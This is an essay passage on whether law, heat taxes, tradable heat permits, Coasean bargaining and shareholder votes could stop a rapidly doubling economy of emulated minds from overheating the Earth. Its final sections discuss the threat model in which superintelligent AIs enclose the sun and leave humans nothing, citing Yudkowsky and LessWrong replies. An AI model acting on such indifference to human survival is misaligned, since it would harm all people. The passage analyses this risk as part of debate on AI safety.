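Holding a polluter liable for climate damage can be hard. In 2015, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his home. He asked it to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protection, in line with its share of historical emissions. In 2025 a German court accepted that large emitters could be liable in principle, but it rejected his claim because the risk to his house was too small. The case took nine and a half years, in which time an economy that doubled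 every month would have doubled 114 times.

Em courts could work much faster. A judge running at 1,000 times human speed could do nine and a half years of work in three and a half days, and human plaintiffs could hire em lawyers cheaply. Hanson also expects good records and tracking devices to make em law easier to enforce. But faster courts would not make the warming appear any sooner, so a court that waited for proof of harm might act only after the economy had released far too much heat.

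Victims also need a defendant who can pay damages. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to sue for harm, and the same legal status could let humans sue AIs. But an em earning a subsistence wage would have almost nothing to pay with. Hanson expects whole families of copies to share liability, which would give victims a richer defendant.

A farmer who won damages might still lose the farm. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that dust and vibration from a cement plant were harming its neighbours. The plant had cost over $45 million and the neighbours' losses came to $185,000, so the court let the plant keep running if it paid them. At today's American prices, the cropland that feeds all 8.3 billion people would be worth about $23 trillion. An economy 256 times as large as today's would produce that much in about seven hours. Land prices would probably rise,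 but a court that awarded only the land's market value could still let ems buy the right to ruin it.

### Taxes, limits and bargains

Taxing heat would make every polluter pay without anyone having to prove who harmed whom. Ideally, a government would set the tax equal to the damage that each extra unit of heat does. But if half of ems' spending goes on energy and cooling, the price of energy, including the tax, must double each time their spending doubles to keep total heat steady. If spending doubled every month, the price would have to rise 4,096-fold in a year.

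A fixed limit on total heat would need no such updating. Suppose governments allowed 2.5 watts per square metre and gave every human an equal share of the permits. Each person could then rent out the right to release about 150 kilowatts of heat, which would earn about $13,000 a year at one cent per kilowatt-hour. The rent would rise as ems competed for permits. Heat is also hard to hide because satellites can detect the infrared light it produces.

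Such permits would turn the climate into something humans owned, but would expose it to the same dangers as their land. People could sell their permits permanently, and a legislature could cancel the permits or issue too many. A single country could also undermine the arrangement. If it produced 1% of the world's waste heat and doubled its output every month while other countries' output stayed constant, it would match their combined output in less than seven months.

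Permits apply an idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that polluters and victims can often bargain to a good outcome if the law first settles who has the right to do what. ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) extends this idea to AI. It argues that AI's harms have no price because nobody has defined the rights involved, and that lawmakers can fix this.

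Suppose an em city gains $10 million a year by heating a valley whose farmers lose $4 million. If the farmers have the right to a cool valley, the city can pay them $7 million to give it up, and both sides gain. If the city has the right to heat the valley, the farmers won't pay the $10 million needed to stop it. The valley gets hot either way, but the farmers receive money only if they hold the right. If their losses exceeded $10 million, bargaining would keep the valley cool, but if the city held the right, the farmers would need enough money to pay it to stop.

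Humans would struggle to pay the whole em economy to limit its energy use. If output and energy use rise together, giving up one doubling means losing as much each year as the economy now produces. Humans with 2.4% of all wealth could not cover that for long. They would also have trouble collecting the money, because each person would benefit from a cooler planet whether or not they contributed.

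Giving humans the right to refuse would create the opposite problem. If each of 8.3 billion people had a veto, ems could hardly ever make a deal and would have a strong reason to get the law changed. If a majority could instead sell on everyone's behalf, people who wanted to keep their farms would still lose them.

Compensation could keep people alive without preserving the outdoors. Growing enough wheat under lamps to feed one person takes about 6 kilowatts, and another kilowatt might cool a well-insulated home. Doing both for everyone would use 58 terawatts, adding only about 0.1 watts per square metre to the Earth's waste heat. Humans could live this way on a planet 12°C hotter, if someone built the shelters in time. But they would rely on machines for air, food and cooling, and a long power cut could kill them.

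### What human shareholders could do

Human investors would have a chance to limit the heat before they lost control of the economy. In the earlier example where humans spend half their returns, they still hold about 76% of all wealth after ten monthly doublings. If energy use started at today's level and grew as fast as output, waste heat would reach 41 watts per square metre by then. Humans would still own most of the companies producing it, and they would share a reason to vote for limits because they need a livable planet.

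Humans would have less influence if the em economy started small. If it first used 1% of the energy used today, it would take almost 17 months to reach the same level of heat, and by then the human share of wealth would have fallen to about 24%.

Shareholders can change what a company does, but only slowly. In 2021 the small investment fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded larger investors to elect three of its candidates to the board. The campaign took about six months, in which time an em economy would double six times. Most companies hold regular shareholder meetings only once a year. Human owners would do better to write a heat limit into each company's rules beforehand, so that it took effect without another vote.

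Restraint by human-owned companies would achieve little if em-owned companies kept growing. If humans owned three-quarters of the economy and froze their energy use, while ems owned the rest and doubled theirs every month, total energy use would still double in about ten weeks. Human owners might slow the ems by refusing to sell them chips or power, but ems could eventually make their own. The human owners would need a law that bound everyone, and they would have the best chance of getting one while they still owned most of the economy.

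### Sparing the Earth a little sunlight

If industry did move into space, ems might not agree to leave the Earth alone, even if they had to give up very little to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument about superintelligent AI in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines AIs surrounding the sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth, they would give up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

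Trade would not necessarily save the Earth either. When cars replaced horses, many owners sent their horses to slaughter because feeding them cost more than their work was worth. Humans would be in the same position if AIs could get more value from the Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in exchange for it.

Yudkowsky later stressed that he was refuting only the claim that the size of the solar system makes uncaring AIs safe. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, so the argument depends on whether the AIs want humans to survive. LessWrong replies to *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* mostly challenge the assumption that the AIs would not care about humans at all.

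One commenter changes the analogy so that you own a company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault takes it over and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. If you then asked him for $77 a year so that you don't starve, he would probably agree, because you would be asking to keep something you already had. Another commenter notes that Arnault has given away roughly 0.1% of his wealth, which is far more than the fraction the Earth needs. Critics answer that he gives to causes he likes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that an AI might not choose humans as a cause.

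Ems seem more likely than an arbitrary AI to care a little about biological humans, since they start out as people with human memories. Humans already set aside national parks, though often on land that isn't worth much for anything else. But ems who cared a little would protect humans only if they were willing to pay the full cost. One commenter points out that an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival would let you die if saving you cost more.

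Owning land might not give humans a legal right to the sunlight that falls on it. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau hotel build a tower that shaded the pool of the hotel next door, because the neighbour's ownership of the pool gave it no legal right to the light.

To keep the Earth livable, the owners of collectors around the sun would have to leave the gap for sunlight and also direct the collectors' waste heat away from the Earth or shield the planet from it. Another reply on LessWrong notes that the collectors would give off infrared heat, and the Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it gets from the sun. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, doubling the energy that the Earth absorbs would warm it by about 54°C.

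Sparing the Earth would also require the largest sacrifice at the start. Ems could protect the planet by giving up a tiny fraction of their energy once industry filled the solar system, but while industry was still on the Earth, they would have to limit the energy use of their whole economy. If that economy doubled every month, they would have to decide whether to limit it within the first year, probably before they had many factories off the planet.
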